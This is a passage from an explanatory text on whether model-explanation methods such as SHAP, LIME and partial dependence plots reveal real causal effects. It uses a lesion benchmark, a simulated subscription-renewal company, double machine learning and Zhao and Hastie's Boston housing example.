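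The second benchmark uses slices from brain scans of healthy adults, with three to five artificial lesions added. A network learned to tell regular lesions from irregular ones. The table shows the two error measures (lower is better), first for all importance values and then only for the parts of the image with values above 0.9, where the maximum is 1.

| Method | Distance, all parts | Share outside lesions, all parts | Distance, above 0.9 | Share outside lesions, above 0.9 |
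|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 0.956 | 0.185 | 1.000 |
| Sobel filter | 0.137 | 0.950 | 0.276 | 1.000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |

PatternLocal is barely better than LIME and worse than both edge filters when all importance values are counted. Above the threshold, it has the shortest distance of any method tested, and the filters fall behind because these lesions have soft edges. Gjølbye and colleagues consider the thresholded comparison more realistic because people look at the most important regions and ignore the rest. That is reasonable, but the ranking depends on using the threshold. Even above it, 83% of PatternLocal's importance lies outside the lesions, partly because superpixels don't follow the lesions' outlines. Integrated Gradients puts a smaller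 share outside on average, though its results vary widely from slice to slice.

PatternLocal also needs training data in which the same part of the image shows the same thing in every image. Brain scans meet this condition because radiologists take them from standard angles. In holiday photographs, the top left corner may be sky in one picture and a face in the next, so a covariance computed across them would mean little.

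### Which customers renew their subscriptions

Suppressors get weight although they are unrelated to the target. Inputs that are related to the target can also mislead. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, shows this with a simulated company. The article is part of the SHAP software's documentation, and Scott Lundberg, who introduced SHAP, co-wrote it.

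The company wants to predict which of 10,000 customers will renew their subscriptions. Its model uses gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of those before it. This is not a neural network, but the problems come from the data and would affect a network in the same way. The model has eight inputs. Because Dillon and colleagues wrote the equations that generate the customers, they could compare the SHAP values with the true effect of changing each input in the simulated world. Five of the inputs show what can happen:

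| Input | Effect according to SHAP values | True effect on renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | Positive | None |
| Discount | Negative | Small and positive |
| Advertising aimed at the customer | Positive | None |
| Sales calls | Positive but too small | Positive |
| State of the economy | Positive, about right | Positive |

The SHAP values correctly describe the model, which predicts more renewals among customers who report more bugs. This prediction is useful to a finance department forecasting revenue, but it is no reason to add bugs to the product.

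Bug reports and discounts are both misleading because customers' need for the product is a confounder that the company doesn't record. Customers who need the product use it more, run into more bugs, bother to report them, and renew. Salespeople give the largest discounts to customers who seem likely to leave.

In the published equations, customers whose discounts are ten percentage points larger have about 0.66 units less need on average. The lower need subtracts about 0.12 in the formula that determines renewal, while the larger discount adds only 0.005. A raw comparison of discounts and renewals therefore reflects almost entirely the hidden effect of need.

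Advertising is a stranger case because the model has the inputs it needs to get the answer right. The company advertises more to customers who use the product a lot and to those with a recent upgrade. Usage and upgrades both affect renewal, and the model includes both. But boosted trees tend to learn simple rules, and advertising conveniently summarises the two real causes, so the model relies on it instead. Loftus and colleagues' random forest similarly used parental income in place of school funding. The advertising result is dangerous because it sounds plausible. Managers would question a report that bugs improve retention, but they might well believe one that advertising does.

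Customer interactions mediate part of the effect of sales calls on renewal. Each call adds 0.005 to the renewal formula directly, 0.015 through the extra interaction it creates, and 0.018 by raising the customer's need for the product. Because interactions are also an input of the model, SHAP attributes part of the calls' effect to them. Dillon and colleagues trained a second model on sales calls alone, and its SHAP values came closer to the true effect. This works because calls are random in the simulation. A real sales team would choose whom to call, and leaving out the other inputs would then reintroduce confounding.

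### Double machine learning

To estimate the effect of advertising on renewal itself, Dillon and colleagues used double machine learning, a form of backdoor adjustment that allows for curves and interactions among the control variables. It has three steps:

1. Train a model to predict advertising from the control variables, and subtract its predictions from the actual advertising.
2. Train another model to predict renewal from the same variables, and subtract its predictions from the actual renewals.
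3. Regress what is left of renewal on what is left of advertising.

The first step leaves the part of advertising that the controls cannot account for. If advertising causes renewal, customers who received more of it than predicted from the controls should also renew more often than predicted. This is the calculation in the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, with flexible models instead of linear regressions.

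This flexibility would correct the office network's surrogate, which gave complaints a coefficient of 0.5. A flexible model can predict complaints from temperature, except for their random noise, and a flexible model of the output leaves no residual. The slope in the third step is therefore zero, which is the true effect.

The version of double machine learning that Dillon and colleagues used would not repair the surrogate for the lender's AND function. It fits a single slope for everyone, so it would weight the two groups as before and return 0.265 again.

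With the other seven inputs as controls, the method found no evidence that advertising affects renewal (P = 0.85), which agrees with the simulation's equations. In the simulation, advertising equals 90% to 99% of a customer's usage, plus a fixed amount after a recent upgrade, so it hardly varies once usage and upgrades are known. With so little variation in real data, the same result could be consistent with both no effect and an effect large enough to matter.

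Double machine learning wrongly estimated a large negative effect for the discount, even with all the other inputs as controls, because none of them is a good enough proxy for the customer's need. Data from more customers would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias. The company could offer discounts at random, which would break the link between discount and need. If it cannot do that, it may find some partial randomness to use. For example, it may have emailed a random selection of customers to encourage them to try a new feature. Or it may give a discount to every customer above a certain revenue, in which case analysts can compare customers just above and just below that threshold.

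Dillon and colleagues suggest that an analyst who is unsure whether to control for an input should usually do so, because controlling for too much tends to hide real effects, while controlling for too little tends to produce false ones. The number of bugs reported in their own simulation is an exception. It is a collider, because it depends on both the number of bugs encountered and the customer's need for the product. Among customers with the same number of reports, those who encountered more bugs tend to need the product less, so controlling for reports would make bugs look more harmful than they are.

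### When a plot of the model shows an effect in the world

Zhao and Hastie set two main conditions for reading a partial dependence plot as an effect on the real outcome: the model must predict well, and the inputs other than the studied one must satisfy the backdoor criterion. They also require a suitable plotting tool, but this is easy to meet. Checking the backdoor criterion requires a causal diagram, and therefore knowledge of the subject.

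In the retention example, the economy meets both conditions. The discount fails the second because need leaves a backdoor path open, and sales calls fail it because calls cause interactions. Advertising meets the second condition, since usage and upgrades block all its backdoor paths, but the model's function is wrong about advertising. Testing the model's accuracy on more customers would probably not expose the error. Hardly any customer gets a lot of advertising without high usage or a recent upgrade, so a model can predict well for real customers and still be wrong about the combinations the plot relies on.

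Zhao and Hastie apply the conditions to estimate the effect of air pollution on house prices in 506 areas around Boston. They assume that pollution does not affect the other inputs, such as crime rates and the number of rooms, and that those inputs block every backdoor path. In plots from three kinds of model, prices hardly changed with the nitrogen oxide concentration until it reached about 0.67 on the data's scale, where they dropped. Separate curves for each area showed the same drop nearly everywhere. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the drop is causal or comes from something missing from the data.

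Distance from the main employment centres fails the second condition, because location affects crime and other inputs. In the raw data, houses further out cost more. With the other inputs held fixed, the model's predicted price falls with distance, mostly in the areas closest to the centres. Zhao and Hastie assume that nothing else in the data determines location, so they interpret the raw trend as its total effect. They interpret the model's curve as the direct effect. Buyers may avoid the centres because of crime but pay more for a shorter commute. An analyst who mistook the model's curve for the total effect would get the sign wrong, as in the school funding example.

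In Zhao and Hastie's car data, three models of fuel economy all showed a small effect of acceleration with the other inputs held fixed, but the sign of the effect differed between them. Such a difference between models that predict about equally well is a warning that the answer depends on the choice of model, because the data do not determine it.

### Explanations in business research

Researchers often skip these checks. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) describes "an alarming trend" in business research. Researchers use methods such as SHAP and LIME, which are designed to explain a model, to make claims about the data, such as which way a variable affects an outcome and how strongly.

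The paper also compared such explanations with the inputs' true effects. Neither SHAP nor LIME reliably recovered the direction or relative strength of those effects, even when the models predicted well. The paper attributes this to correlated inputs, nonlinear effects and interactions, which allow many models to predict equally well while relying on different inputs.

Even without confounding, a researcher can get the sign wrong by misreading a SHAP value. For a linear model with independent inputs, a SHAP value is the input's weight times the difference between the input and its average. The first lender adds 3 points per unit of savings, so an applicant whose savings are one unit below average gets a SHAP value of −3 for savings. A researcher who reads the minus sign as the direction of the effect would conclude that savings count against applicants. Dividing the SHAP value by the difference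 of −1 gives the correct slope of 3.

Averaging explanations over several models or runs helped a little, but some explanations were still badly wrong. Agreement between models was more informative. When different models that predicted equally well gave similar explanations, those explanations were usually closer to the truth, especially in how they ranked the inputs.

This makes agreement between models a sensible check for problems like the advertising one, where one model might rely on advertising and another on usage. It would not have caught the discount problem. Customers with large discounts do renew less often, so every accurate model trained on the company's records would lead to the same wrong conclusion, that discounts drive customers away.
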